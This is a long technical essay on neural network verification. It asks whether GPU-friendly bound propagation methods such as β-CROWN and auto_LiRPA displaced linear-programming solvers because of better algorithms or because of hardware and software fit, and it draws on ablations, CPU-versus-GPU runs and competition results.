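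Xu and colleagues plotted this effect for one of their problems. The linear program built on the initial limits gave a much tighter bound than propagation with untuned slopes, but the tuned bound became tighter than the linear program's within the 200 gradient steps plotted. A new linear program built from the improved limits was slightly tighter again. Solvers therefore also gain from tuned limits, but most solver-based verifiers of the time took their limits from untuned propagation or interval arithmetic.

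Tuning everything at once makes the problem non-concave, so gradient ascent may settle on a poor, though still sound, solution. It also requires many variables, since in a network with L layers of d neurons, the number of slopes used to compute the limits grows as L²d². Wang and colleagues therefore let all the neurons in a layer share one set of slopes and multipliers, which reduces the growth to L²d.

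### One bounding rule per operation

Both kinds of tuning assume that someone has already written the bound as a program that PyTorch can differentiate. Until 2020, researchers did this separately for each type of network. In *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond*, Xu, Shi and colleagues (2020) cite separate derivations for residual, graph convolutional and recurrent networks and for Transformers. They compare this with the time before automatic differentiation, when researchers wrote their own gradient code for every network design. Their PyTorch library, auto_LiRPA, derives bounds automatically, as automatic differentiation does for gradients.

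The library works on a computational graph, which has a node for each operation in the network and an arrow from each node to the operations that use its result. It has one bounding rule for each type of operation. At each step, the bound on the output is a weighted sum of some nodes' values, plus a constant. The rule for a node replaces that node's weight with weights on its inputs. For a matrix multiplication, the rule multiplies the weight by the matrix. For an addition, it passes the same weight to both inputs. For a ReLU, it picks the lower or upper bounding line according to the sign of the weight.

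The program starts at the output with a weight of 1 and works backwards. It applies a node's rule only after processing every later node that uses that node's value, and adds up the weights from each. For example, f = h + ReLU(h) with h = 3x is a tiny version of the shortcut connections in residual networks. The addition gives a weight of 1 to h and 1 to the ReLU. The program doesn't process h yet, because the ReLU also uses it. The ReLU's rule gives h a further weight of α, for a total of 1 + α. The program then multiplies by 3, which gives the lower bound 3(1 + α)x.

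Waiting also makes some bounds tighter. If the subtraction in ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) uses a single ReLU node twice, that node receives the weights 1 and −1. These add up to 0 before any relaxation happens, so the bound is exactly 0. The earlier bound was −0.5 because the two ReLUs were separate neurons.

Applying the rules gives the bound automatically. Every rule consists of ordinary PyTorch operations, so PyTorch can differentiate the bound with respect to the slopes, the multipliers or the network's own weights without extra code. To support a new architecture, a developer has to add rules only for operations that the library doesn't cover yet. Xu, Shi and colleagues ran the same algorithm on DenseNet and ResNeXt, two image networks with many branching paths, and on an LSTM and a Transformer that classify the sentiment of sentences. For the Transformer, the input region contained every sentence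 that can be made by replacing up to six words with synonyms. With ordinary training, interval arithmetic proved 0.6% of the test sentences robust, and the library's tightest setting proved 38.7% robust.

Tight limits on hidden neurons still need a separate backward walk from each layer, so the library also has modes that need less computation, such as one that uses interval arithmetic for the hidden limits and a single backward walk for the output. According to LeCates and Wu, auto_LiRPA computes the bounds for both α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, the two best performers in the 2024 and 2025 competitions.

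### Batching and tuning tested separately

The best evidence for the importance of gradients is an ablation, an experiment that removes parts of a method to see how much each contributes. In an appendix to the Fast-and-Complete paper, Xu and colleagues compared three versions of their verifier with the solver-based BaBSR: one with batching but fixed slopes, one with tuned slopes but no batching, and one with both. They classed properties of the Base network as easy if BaBSR took under 800 seconds, medium if it took up to 2,400, and hard if it took longer. The table gives the average time in seconds, with speed relative to BaBSR in brackets.

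| Version | Base, easy | Base, medium | Base, hard | Wide | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BaBSR | 522 | 1,335 | 2,875 | 3,326 | 2,855 |
| Batching, fixed slopes | 587 (0.89) | 1,470 (0.91) | 3,014 (0.95) | 3,457 (0.96) | 2,999 (0.95) |
| Tuned slopes, no batching | 94 (5.6) | 362 (3.7) | 1,384 (2.1) | 737 (4.5) | 287 (9.9) |
| Tuned slopes and batching | 12 (44) | 42 (32) | 634 (4.5) | 375 (8.9) | 82 (35) |

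Batching with fixed slopes was slightly slower than the linear programs on every set. Tuned slopes made the verifier 2 to 10 times as fast as BaBSR even with one split at a time, and adding batching made it 4.5 to 44 times as fast. Xu and colleagues wrote "Optimized bounds are critical!" about the ablation on their poster for the paper.

The two changes reinforce each other because the total time is roughly the number of subproblems multiplied by the time per subproblem. Tighter bounds reduce the first and batching reduces the second. The combined speedup is larger than this explains. On the easy properties it is 44, whereas multiplying the separate speedups (0.89 × 5.6) predicts 5.

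The gap arises because each further level of splitting can double the number of subproblems, so a batch of 400 makes up for between eight and nine extra levels. If fixed slopes leave the bounds so loose that the tree needs 20 more levels, it can have up to a million times as many subproblems, which batching can't offset. Once tuning the slopes has made the tree small enough to finish, batching helps by reducing the time per subproblem.

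The batching-only figures probably stay between 0.89 and 0.96, on sets of very different difficulty, because the verifier passed its open subproblems to a linear-programming solver when the list reached 12,000. With fixed slopes the list would fill quickly, and the run would then consist mostly of linear programs, like BaBSR's. The one-hour limit also narrows the range of results on the harder sets, but it can't explain the figure for the easy set, where BaBSR solved every property in under 800 seconds.

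The time limit also affects the last row. The full verifier timed out on 13% of the hard properties. If each timeout counts as 3,600 seconds, timeouts account for about 470 seconds of its 634-second average, so the speedup of 4.5 understates the gain on the properties it did solve.

However, the ablation compares tuning with batching over subproblems, not with the GPU itself. The version without batching still ran on the GTX 1080 Ti, with a batch size of 1, and could use it to compute the limits of many neurons at once and to run its gradient steps. So the table shows that a GPU and batching achieved nothing without tuned slopes, but it can't show how well tuned slopes would have worked without a GPU.

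GPUPoly, by contrast, used the GPU without gradients, and it computed bounds far faster than DeepPoly but no tighter. Xu and colleagues are competitors, but their point that its CUDA code made gradients hard to obtain fits GPUPoly's design. It uses special storage formats and custom matrix multiplication, which are outside any library that could record and differentiate them.

Fixed slopes also give a verifier no way to use extra time, so a faster GPU would only compute the same bounds sooner. On one adversarially trained MNIST network, Wang and colleagues report that propagation with fixed slopes proved 1.0% of 200 images robust in 0.1 seconds per image. β-CROWN proved 70.5% in 21 seconds per image, and an attack program showed that at most 76.5% could be proved. β-CROWN uses both tuning and splitting, so this comparison doesn't separate their effects.

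Gradients on a GPU aren't sufficient either. SDP-FO is a gradient-based GPU verifier that uses a tighter and more complicated relaxation, semidefinite programming. When Wang and colleagues compared it with β-CROWN on two adversarially trained networks, SDP-FO took 178 minutes per bound on average, and β-CROWN got consistently tighter bounds in 3 minutes. Lagrangian decomposition, the GPU method behind the BDD+ verifier in the earlier comparison, solves each layer in closed form and adjusts multipliers to make the layers consistent. Xu and colleagues report that it typically needs hundreds of iterations for one subproblem, while they used ten gradient steps. Propagation suits gradient tuning because each step is a single backward pass and the first bound is already usable.

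### Certified training as the source of differentiable bounds

Differentiable bounds were used in certified training before complete verifiers adopted them, which suggests another explanation for the shift. Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights to lower its loss, a measure of error, on each training image. Certified training lowers an upper bound on the loss over the whole region around each image, so that a verifier can later prove the network robust there. The optimizer needs the gradient of this bound with respect to the weights, so certified training requires bounds that are differentiable as well as fast. Xu and colleagues cite several such methods from 2018, including one by Wong and Kolter and one by Mirman and colleagues. The latter is DiffAI, short for differentiable abstract interpretation, which was used to train the "robust" networks in GPUPoly's tests.

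Solvers are too slow for certified training. In the auto_LiRPA paper, an epoch (one pass through the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10) for a seven-layer network on four GTX 1080 Ti cards took 11.9 seconds with ordinary training and 33.4 seconds with certified training. The certified run therefore processed about 1,500 images per second, computing a bound and its gradient for each. BaBSR took about 2.3 seconds per branch in the comparison described earlier. The gap is more than a thousandfold, though the comparison is rough because the networks and bounds differ.

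Certified training also pushed researchers towards general graphs. Earlier methods bounded the margin between the correct label and every other label, so the work grew with the number of labels. Training this way took 56 seconds per epoch on CIFAR-10, which has ten labels, and ran out of memory on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200. Because auto_LiRPA accepts any graph, Xu, Shi and colleagues could make the loss the last node and compute a single bound on it. With this method, which they call loss fusion, certified training took 3 to 5 times as long as ordinary training on both datasets.

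So by 2020 the code for computing batched, differentiable bounds on GPUs already existed, and certified training was a main reason for it. Complete verifiers could reuse it. If PyTorch can differentiate a program with respect to the weights, a developer can get gradients for the slopes with almost no change, by marking the slopes as variables. On this account, the GPU and automatic differentiation were not separate causes, because verifiers got both from code that researchers had written for another purpose. Nobody had written comparable code around linear-programming solvers because they were not useful for training.

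This explains the timing better than the performance. Certified training doesn't need tuned slopes, because the optimizer adjusts the weights until loose bounds become tight enough. Complete verifiers often have to handle networks that weren't trained this way, and in the ablation the untuned bounds failed on those networks. The idea of tuning the lines was also older than the library. Xu, Shi and colleagues mention earlier methods that used an optimizer to choose better linear bounds but needed much more computation. Certified training supplied the code, and Fast-and-Complete combined it with tuning and branch and bound.

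### Whether developers could have written the gradients by hand

Automatic differentiation wasn't strictly necessary. Wang and colleagues give the β-CROWN bound as a closed formula when the limits on the hidden neurons are fixed, and its gradient can be derived with ordinary calculus. They still used an automatic differentiation library to compute their gradients.

The hand-written version is short. It first finds the input x* at which the current linear bound is lowest, by checking the sign of each coefficient. It then runs x* forward through the network, replacing each ReLU with the line that the bound used for it. The gradient for a slope is the neuron's weight in the bound times its input in this forward run, and the gradient for a multiplier is the amount by which the neuron's input violates the split. In the small example at α = 0, the bound is −0.5x − 0.5, which is lowest at x* = 1.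 The first neuron has weight 1 and input 1, so the gradient is 1, as before. At α = 1, the lowest point is x* = −1 and the gradient is −1. One forward run gives every gradient. It uses the same matrix products as the bound, so GPUPoly's developers could have added it to their CUDA code.

If a hand-written gradient is wrong, the program picks poor slopes and gets a loose bound, but the bound is still valid as long as the code that computes it is correct.

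Tuning the hidden limits is harder to program by hand. Those limits enter the final bound through u/(u − l) and −ul/(u − l), and each limit comes from its own backward pass with its own slopes. Hand-written code would have to carry the gradient back through all those passes in the right order and handle shared slopes correctly. It would also need changes for every new operation and every shortcut connection. This is possible, since researchers did the equivalent for network training before automatic differentiation became common, but it would slow down every experiment.

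The pace of the work suggests how much automatic differentiation mattered. Xu, Shi and colleagues released the auto_LiRPA paper in February 2020, Fast-and-Complete followed in November, and β-CROWN in March 2021. The three papers shared many authors, and the later methods could reuse the earlier differentiable code. β-CROWN added one term at each ReLU layer in the backward pass, and the library computed the new gradients. Without automatic differentiation, the same ideas would probably have arrived later, and fewer groups could have tried them.

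Developers who have since rebuilt these tools for speed have kept the automatic gradients. LeCates and Wu wrote Luna in about 20,000 lines of C++ to avoid Python's start-up time and the difficulty of calling Python from other verifiers. They wrote their own bounding rules and graph code, but Luna still stores its slopes as Torch arrays that track gradients and passes them to an optimizer. They compared Luna with auto_LiRPA on servers without GPUs, giving both programs 40 CPU cores per job and 20 gradient steps. Luna was faster on all 11 sets of problems from the 2025 competition. It finished 170 of the 200 problems from the CIFAR-100 image dataset within the 300-second limit, while auto_LiRPA finished 100.

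## The case that the algorithm would have won on any hardware

A third explanation of the shift is that propagation won because it is the better algorithm. A program can tune slopes and split multipliers on any processor. On this view, tuned propagation gets the linear program's bounds with far less arithmetic, so it would have overtaken the solvers even if every verifier had run on an ordinary CPU. A theorem supports the claim about the bounds. The evidence on speed comes from runs without a GPU, which the β-CROWN and Fast-and-Complete papers report in their appendices.

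### Why tuned propagation can match the linear program

On the small network f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), the linear program and propagation with α = 0.5 both gave a lower bound of −0.5 because they search for the same kind of proof.

Write y₁ and y₂ for the two ReLU outputs. The linear program minimises y₁ − y₂, and the constraints that matter are y₁ ≥ 0, y₁ ≥ x, y₂ ≤ (x + 1)/2 and −1 ≤ x ≤ 1. One way to prove a lower bound is to add up multiples of these constraints. Take 1 − γ times y₁ ≥ 0 and γ times y₁ ≥ x, for some γ between 0 and 1. The sum is y₁ ≥ γx. Adding −y₂ ≥ −(x + 1)/2 gives

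y₁ − y₂ ≥ (γ − 0.5)x − 0.5.

This is the line that CROWN produces with slope α = γ. The slope is therefore the share of the weight on the triangle's side y ≥ z, and the rest is on the side y ≥ 0. Finding the best multiples is the dual problem, and the best dual value of a linear program equals its minimum. Here the best γ is 0.5, which gives a minimum of −0.5.

Wang and colleagues prove this for whole networks, with splits included. They take an optimal dual solution, in which each unstable neuron has a multiplier μ on the constraint y ≥ 0 and a multiplier γ on the constraint y ≥ z, and set α = γ/(μ + γ). They set each β to the multiplier on the matching split constraint. Propagation with these values returns the linear program's minimum. No other values give a higher bound, because every choice of α and β corresponds to a dual solution. Salman and colleagues had shown the equivalence in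 2019 for networks without splits, where only the slopes α are optimized.

The small network also shows what β does. Suppose the verifier has split only the first neuron and turned it on, while the second keeps its limits of −1 and 1. Then f = x − ReLU(x), and propagation gives the line 0.5x − 0.5, which falls to −1 at x = −1. Subtracting βx for the split gives (0.5 − β)x − 0.5, so β = 0.5 raises the bound to −0.5, which is also what the linear program gives on this half. On the other half, where the first neuron is off, the line is (β − 0.5)x − 0.5, and β = 0.5 also gives −0.5.

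If both methods use the same bounds on the hidden neurons and the same splitting rule, a fully tuned propagation verifier discards the same subproblems as a solver-based one and searches the same tree. Any speed advantage must then come from spending less time on each subproblem.

Wang and colleagues stopped tuning after 20 steps of Adam, a standard optimizer for training networks, so their bounds could be somewhat looser than the linear program's. Once every unstable neuron has been split, only the multipliers remain to be tuned, and the bound is a concave function of them. Gradient ascent then converges to the exact answer, so the verifier is complete without calling a solver. Wang and colleagues note that most runs finish or time out long before that point.

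### Better limits on the hidden neurons

The theorem assumes that both methods use the same limits l and u. But propagation can also tune these limits, whereas a linear program holds them fixed. This is how propagation reached −0.5 in the earlier example with an extra layer, where the linear program reached −0.75.

Wang and colleagues measured how much the limits matter on seven adversarially trained networks, with 200 images for each. They built linear programs from limits computed by three methods: an early propagation method by Wong and Kolter, plain CROWN, and CROWN with tuned slopes. The table gives the share of images each method proved robust on four of the networks, with average time per image in brackets.

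| Network | Linear program, Wong and Kolter limits | Linear program, CROWN limits | Linear program, tuned limits | Tuned propagation alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST CNN-A-Adv | 0.5% (16 s) | 3.5% (22 s) | 14.0% (40 s) | 14.0% (2.7 s) |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-B-Adv | 14.5% (612 s) | 21.5% (941 s) | 21.5% (977 s) | 21.5% (5.5 s) |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-B-Adv-4 | 41.0% (1,361 s) | 45.0% (1,570 s) | 45.0% (1,451 s) | 45.0% (4.0 s) |
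| CIFAR-10 CNN-A-Mix | 19.0% (84 s) | 24.0% (119 s) | 25.0% (95 s) | 25.0% (2.3 s) |

The last two columns agree on all seven networks. The theorem predicts this if the tuning gets close to its optimum, because none of these runs splits any neurons. The source of the limits mattered more than the solver. On the MNIST network, better limits raised the linear program's result from 0.5% to 14%, and the solver then proved nothing beyond what propagation had.

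The linear programs took 15 to 360 times as long as tuned propagation. That ratio can't be credited to the algorithm alone, because the propagation probably ran on a GPU.

A solver still finds better bounds in one case, on small fully connected networks. Wang and colleagues had Gurobi compute some of the bounds on hidden neurons by mixed-integer programming, on 16 CPU threads, and gave it 80% of the time budget before branch and bound began. Mixed-integer programming can find exact bounds. In the example with the extra layer, where h = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) and f = −ReLU(h), it would show that h is always 0, and so f = 0, without any splits. Tuned propagation gives a lower bound of only −0.5. Wang and colleagues say that the mixed-integer approach doesn't scale beyond very small networks, but on those networks the best verifier combined it with propagation.

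### The same verifier with and without a GPU

Wang and colleagues repeated their test on the Base, Wide and Deep networks with β-CROWN on a CPU. On one core of an AMD Ryzen 9 5950X, β-CROWN with the FSB splitting rule averaged 249 seconds on Base, 178 on Wide and 47 on Deep. On an Nvidia RTX 3090 GPU, it averaged 118, 78 and 5.7 seconds. They conclude that the GPU makes the verifier at least twice as fast, but that the good performance "does not only come from GPU acceleration".

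The factor of two is too low, because timeouts make up most of these averages. The paper doesn't state how it counts a property that runs out of time, but its numbers are consistent with counting each timeout as the full 3,600 seconds. Among six versions of β-CROWN tested on Wide, the two that timed out on four properties averaged 148 and 149 seconds, and the four that timed out on two properties averaged between 78 and 103. With 100 properties, four timeouts at 3,600 seconds add 144 seconds to the average and two add 72, so each average is a little higher than its timeouts alone would make it.

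Subtracting the timeouts leaves the average time on the properties that the verifier solved. The table gives this average next to the published one, with the number of solved properties in brackets. Nothing timed out on Deep, so the two averages are the same.

| Processor | Base: published (s) | Base: solved only (s) | Wide: published (s) | Wide: solved only (s) | Deep (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
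| 1 CPU core | 249 | 110 (96) | 178 | 35 (96) | 47 |
| 16 CPU cores | 223 | 82 (96) | 172 | 30 (96) | 44 |
| 1 GPU | 118 | 10.5 (97) | 78 | 6.4 (98) | 5.7 |

The GPU was about 10 times as fast as one CPU core on Base, 5 times as fast on Wide and 8 times as fast on Deep. The figure for Deep is the most reliable and needs no correction, because the verifier explored an average of 41.12 branches on every processor, so all the runs almost certainly searched the same trees.

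The corrected figures for Base and Wide are rougher. The GPU solved one more property on Base and two more on Wide, presumably hard ones, since the CPU couldn't finish them in an hour. They raise the GPU's average and make it look slower than it was. For example, if the extra property on Base took the GPU six minutes, its other 96 averaged about 7 seconds and the ratio is 16, not 10. Any overrun on the timeouts would also distort the ratio, because subtracting the timeouts leaves only about 10 seconds of the GPU's average on Base.

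The same subtraction makes tuning the hidden limits look more valuable. When Wang and colleagues turned off the joint tuning but kept the slopes and multipliers of the final bound, the published average rose only from 118 to 140 seconds on Base and from 78 to 91 on Wide. The average on the solved properties rose about threefold, from 10.5 to 33 seconds on Base and from 6.4 to 19 on Wide. On Deep, which is easy, the verifier was slightly faster without joint tuning. The gain comes almost entirely from the start of the run, because the team computed the hidden limits once for the whole problem and then updated only those of the split neurons. Recomputing them in every subproblem took too long to be worthwhile.

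### Separating the algorithm from the GPU

On Base, β-CROWN on a GPU explored 4,000 times as many branches per second as the solver-based BaBSR. On one CPU core, β-CROWN explored about 32 branches per second, 73 times BaBSR's rate, and the GPU increased that rate another 56-fold. By this measure, the algorithm and the GPU contributed about equally to the gap.

But branches per second mostly reflects the few runs that filled the whole hour. Time on the solved properties is closer to what a user would notice, and the algorithm matters more by that measure. After subtracting timeouts in the same way, BaBSR averaged about 1,675 seconds on the 64 properties it solved on Base, 2,170 on the 51 it solved on Wide and 2,210 on the 61 it solved on Deep. β-CROWN on one core was 15, 61 and 47 times as fast, and it also solved the harder properties that BaBSR missed. Using a GPU made β-CROWN another 5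 to 10 times as fast.

The gap between the two measures comes from how the search tree grows. On Base the GPU explored 26 times as many branches as one core and solved one more property. If each level of splitting doubles the number of subproblems, exploring 26 times as many branches adds fewer than five levels.

These ratios have several weaknesses:

- BaBSR's times come from a different machine, so the algorithm's share of the gap includes any difference between the processors.
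- β-CROWN used the newer FSB splitting rule in the CPU runs. On the GPU the choice of rule made little difference to the solved properties, but a CPU can afford fewer branches and may depend more on choosing them well.
- BaBSR built its linear programs from untuned limits. Part of the gain attributed to propagation is really a gain from better limits, which a solver could also have used.

The comparison with other GPU verifiers avoids the last of these, because those verifiers didn't use linear-programming solvers for their main bounds either. On Base, β-CROWN on a single core had a lower average time than all six of the other GPU verifiers in the same paper. The best of them, BaDNB, which combines Lagrangian decomposition with the FSB rule, averaged 309 seconds. β-CROWN was ahead because it timed out on four properties and BaDNB on seven. On Wide, three of the GPU verifiers were slightly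 faster than single-core β-CROWN, and on Deep, BaDNB took 10.5 seconds and single-core β-CROWN took 47. So a better algorithm on one core could roughly match a worse one on a GPU, at least on networks this small.

Xu and colleagues ran a similar test in 2020, before split multipliers existed. They compared their Fast-and-Complete verifier on one, two, four and eight CPU cores with the same verifier on one core and a GPU. On one CPU core alone, it was still significantly faster than BaBSR. They call its performance very competitive with GNN-online, a solver-based verifier that runs a small neural network on a GPU to choose the splits.

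The paper gives these CPU times only as a plot, but they can be roughly estimated from its other results. GNN-online was 1.5 to 2.5 times as fast as BaBSR across the five sets of properties. If "competitive" means roughly as fast as GNN-online, propagation without a GPU was also only about 1.5 to 2.5 times as fast as BaBSR in 2020, while the GPU version was 4.5 to 44 times as fast. Xu and colleagues also report that the GPU was much faster than eight cores, with a larger gap on Wide and Deep than on Base.

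The case for the algorithm is therefore much stronger for β-CROWN than for its predecessor. A developer without a GPU would have had a modest reason to give up the solver in 2020, and a much stronger one by 2021, when split multipliers and separately tuned hidden limits were available.

### What more CPU cores would have changed

β-CROWN gained little from extra cores. Going from 1 to 16 cut the time on solved properties from 110 to 82 seconds on Base and from 47 to 44 on Deep. Wang and colleagues suggest that PyTorch's CPU code is the cause. Xu and colleagues also found that the speedup was less than proportional, and they relied on the linear algebra library to share out the matrix products.

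A solver-based verifier could in principle do better here by giving every core its own subproblem. With perfect scaling on 16 cores, BaBSR would explore about 7 branches per second on Base, compared with the 46 that β-CROWN managed on 16 cores. That would shrink the algorithm's advantage from 73-fold to less than 7-fold. But a propagation verifier could also give each core its own subproblem, and then the advantage per core would not change. The CPU results come from one PyTorch program, and a verifier written for CPUs would probably have narrowed the gap with the GPU.

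The table compares Luna, the C++ propagator by LeCates and Wu, with auto_LiRPA on 40 CPU cores for six of the eleven problem sets. The results give some idea of how much room there was for improvement on CPUs.

| Problem set | Instances | Luna: time (s) | auto_LiRPA: time (s) | Luna: finished | auto_LiRPA: finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (aircraft advice) | 184 | 1.41 | 6.19 | 184 | 184 |
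| safeNLP (sentence classification) | 189 | 0.48 | 5.20 | 189 | 189 |
| SAT ReLU (logic formulas written as networks) | 98 | 0.51 | 5.13 | 98 | 98 |
| MalBeWare (malware detection) | 150 | 4.26 | 5.30 | 150 | 150 |
| TLLVerifyBench (two-level lattice networks) | 32 | 18.63 | 45.03 | 32 | 20 |
| CIFAR-100 (image classification) | 200 | 44.88 | 136.59 | 170 | 100 |

Luna's bounds were as tight as auto_LiRPA's or tighter on nine of the eleven sets, so it didn't gain speed by computing looser ones.

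Much of Luna's lead over auto_LiRPA is start-up time. auto_LiRPA never averaged less than 5.1 seconds, even on networks with a single small hidden layer, which suggests that it spends about five seconds on every run loading Python and its libraries. Luna's lead was under six seconds on nine of the eleven sets, and on MalBeWare auto_LiRPA may have done the computation itself faster. Start-up can't explain the results on CIFAR-100 and TLLVerifyBench, where Luna was 3.0 and 2.4 times as fast and finished many more instances. Unlike the averages for β-CROWN, these must also leave out most unfinished runs, because 100 unfinished CIFAR-100 runs at the 300-second limit would by themselves put auto_LiRPA's average at 150 seconds.

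Luna supports only part of the case for the algorithm. It shows that propagation works on CPUs for residual networks with 17 to 19 convolutional layers, which are far larger than Base, Wide and Deep. However, Luna runs without a GPU or Python but still uses the Torch library. LeCates and Wu tested the bounds without branch and bound and left a complete verifier for future work. They didn't compare Luna with a solver or with auto_LiRPA on a GPU.

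A CPU starts to fall short on CIFAR-100. Luna needed about 45 seconds on 40 cores for one round of tuned bounds, before any splitting, and VNN-COMP allows 100 seconds per image. Later rounds would be faster if the verifier kept most of the hidden limits, but the search would still have little time left. Wang and colleagues expected the GPU's advantage to grow on larger networks, and called the three networks in their CPU test "very small ones".

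### Which machines the competitors chose

VNN-COMP gives a different kind of evidence, because each team chooses its own hardware at equal cost. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, list three Amazon cloud machines: one with 64 virtual CPU cores and no GPU, one with 32 cores and an Nvidia A10G, and one with 8 cores and an older V100. Choosing the A10G therefore means giving up half the available CPU cores. Of the seven teams that finished, four chose the A10G machine, including three of the top four, and none chose the V100.

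| Place | Tool | Machine | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 32 cores and A10G | Tuned linear bounds, branch and bound |
| 2 | NeuralSAT | 32 cores and A10G | SMT-style search with propagated bounds |
| 3 | PyRAT | 64 cores, no GPU | Zonotopes, branch and bound |
| 4 | CORA | 32 cores and A10G | Zonotopes, with input and neuron splits |
| 5 | NNV | 32 cores and A10G | Star sets, mostly on the CPU |
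| 6 | nnenum | 64 cores, no GPU | Star sets with a linear-programming solver |
| 7 | SobolBox | 64 cores, no GPU | Sampling and local search, not sound |

A zonotope is a set described by a centre point plus a sum of shared error terms, and a verifier can propagate it through a network with matrix products. Star sets are more flexible because they also allow linear constraints on those terms, but finding a neuron's bounds then usually requires solving a linear program.

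PyRAT placed third, the best result for a CPU. It finished ahead of CORA, which also uses zonotopes and processes them in batches on a GPU. PyRAT's developers had written GPU code for larger ReLU networks but gave up using it to get twice as many cores. The sixth-placed nnenum ran on the same type of machine and relied more on a solver, so comparing the two is the competition's closest test of propagation against solvers on equal CPUs.

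However, the ranking isn't a clean test of either. A tool earns up to 100 points on each benchmark, in proportion to the best tool's score, so skipping benchmarks lowers its total heavily. PyRAT entered all of them, nnenum entered twelve and CORA nine. Kaulen and colleagues' alternative scoring scheme also swaps the positions of nnenum and NNV, which used the GPU only for a method that gives probabilistic guarantees.

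The 2025 rules also reduced the value of speed. Kaulen and colleagues dropped the time bonus that fast tools had earned in earlier years and gave every correct answer within the time limit 10 points. In the β-CROWN runs, which had a one-hour limit, this rule would have put the GPU only slightly ahead of a single CPU core, with 97 solved properties to 96 on Base and 98 to 96 on Wide. The competition's shorter limits favour the GPU more, particularly on image networks like those in the CIFAR-100 benchmark.

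## The claim that this was a hardware lottery

In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) uses the title term for a research idea that wins because it suits "available software and hardware and not because the idea is superior" to the alternatives. An idea that wins this way can still be good. Nobody disputes that bound propagation suits GPUs and PyTorch, but people disagree about whether it would have beaten the solvers without that advantage.

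### Hooker's examples

Hooker's main example is neural networks. By 1989 researchers were using backpropagation, an algorithm that computes gradients, to train convolutional networks, but the field did not widely accept deep networks until decades later. Hooker blames the CPU, which exchanges data with memory through a single channel and so handles large matrix products badly. Deep networks gained wide acceptance after researchers repurposed GPUs, which chip makers had built for video games and film graphics. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network to classify cats. A year later another team solved the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

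Software can have the same effect. Until the mid-1990s, AI students usually had to master LISP or Prolog, two programming languages well suited to logical rules. Hooker argues that this helped keep symbolic AI, which applies such rules to a store of knowledge, dominant for so long. Most researchers who wanted to build a neural network had to write it in a lower-level language such as C++.

The difference between these examples matters for verifiers. Inadequate tools delayed neural networks, a good idea that succeeded once better tools arrived, while LISP and Prolog helped symbolic AI stay dominant.

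Hooker also warns that specialised chips make it more expensive to try anything else. A new chip typically costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years to develop, so manufacturers optimise for operations with a sure market, especially matrix multiplication. Capsule networks, an unusual design for image recognition, run reasonably well on CPUs but very slowly on GPUs and on TPUs, Google's chips for machine learning.

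Hooker admits that it is hard to know whether an idea that failed would have succeeded on other hardware. This is easier to judge for verifiers than for most ideas, because the same program can run with and without a GPU.

### The case for a lottery in verification

Companies and laboratories spent years making GPUs and PyTorch fast at training neural networks. Verifier developers benefited without having to do that work themselves, while no comparable effort had gone into making solvers fast on GPUs. The usual test problems were image classifiers, which consist mostly of large matrix products and so are especially well suited to GPUs.

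Xu and colleagues' description of their own verifier supports this account. They proposed replacing linear programming with propagation because propagation runs efficiently on GPUs and TPUs, and they treated its loose bounds and incompleteness as problems to fix. They therefore chose the method because it suited the hardware and then made it competitive, as one would expect in a hardware lottery.

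Shared software can also influence researchers' choices. *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023), an oral history of natural language processing, describes this in a section on "software lotteries". Researchers in that field used to write their own code or use their group's, and as they moved to common software, ease of implementation began to affect which methods they chose. Verification has also moved toward common software. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT use the auto_LiRPA library, and now so does SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal tool that entered the 2026 competition.

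The lottery claim needs three premises:

- Fit to the tools made a large difference to the result.
- The solver-based approach was not worse on its merits.
- Solvers fell behind because of the cost of building tools for them, not because of how they work.

### How much the fit mattered

A verifier that did nearly as well without a GPU would refute the premise that it succeeded because it suited GPUs. On Base, Wide and Deep, β-CROWN took 5 to 10 times as long on one CPU core as on a GPU, but it solved at most two fewer of every 100 properties within an hour.

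König, Bosman and colleagues made a much broader comparison in *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in Neural Network Verification* (2024), which is also a chapter of König's thesis, *Automated machine learning for neural network verification* (2025). They ran eight complete verifiers on 79 image classifiers, using 100 images per classifier and allowing an hour per problem. Five of the verifiers ran on a single CPU core with 3 GB of memory, and the other three on a GTX 1080 Ti. All used their default settings, whereas competition teams tune their tools to the benchmarks.

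König and colleagues mostly analysed CPU and GPU verifiers separately. Running both for the same time doesn't cost the same, because GPUs are more expensive to rent and a CPU tool can work on a different problem on every core. For a joint comparison, they used the hourly prices of two Amazon machines, $0.0464 without a GPU and $2.176 with one, and divided the GPU verifiers' time by the ratio, 46.9, which left about 77 seconds. They call this comparison illustrative because it rests on many assumptions about prices.

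The table gives the number of problems solved, out of 2,500 for each dataset, in the joint comparison on ReLU networks at ε = 0.012.

| Verifier | Processor | Main source of bounds | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | GPU | Tuned propagation | 2,245 | 1,819 |
| MN-BaB | GPU | Propagation with constraints across several neurons | 2,083 | 1,622 |
| BaDNB | GPU | Lagrangian decomposition | 1,171 | 2,217 |
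| VeriNet | 1 CPU core | Propagation (symbolic intervals) | 1,799 | 841 |
| nnenum | 1 CPU core | Star sets with a linear-programming solver | 1,754 | 76 |
| Marabou | 1 CPU core | SMT solver built on the simplex method | 1,001 | 400 |
| Neurify | 1 CPU core | Propagation (symbolic intervals) | 871 | 915 |
| BaBSB | 1 CPU core | Linear-programming solver | 358 | 307 |

Cutting the time limit from an hour to 77 seconds hardly changed the GPU results. α,β-CROWN solved 2 fewer problems on MNIST and 9 fewer on CIFAR-10, and only BaDNB lost more than 2% on either dataset. If the 5- to 10-fold ratio from the earlier CPU runs holds here, 77 seconds on a GPU correspond to 6 to 13 minutes on one CPU core. α,β-CROWN would then have solved about as many problems on a CPU within the hour, so on networks of this size the GPU mostly affects running time.

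The CIFAR-10 column can mislead because most of the solved problems had counterexamples, which an attack program can often find without computing any bounds. This was true of 2,262 of the 2,364 problems that at least one GPU verifier solved in the full hour. At equal cost, BaDNB found 86 proofs, α,β-CROWN found 61, and nnenum, the best CPU verifier, found 26.

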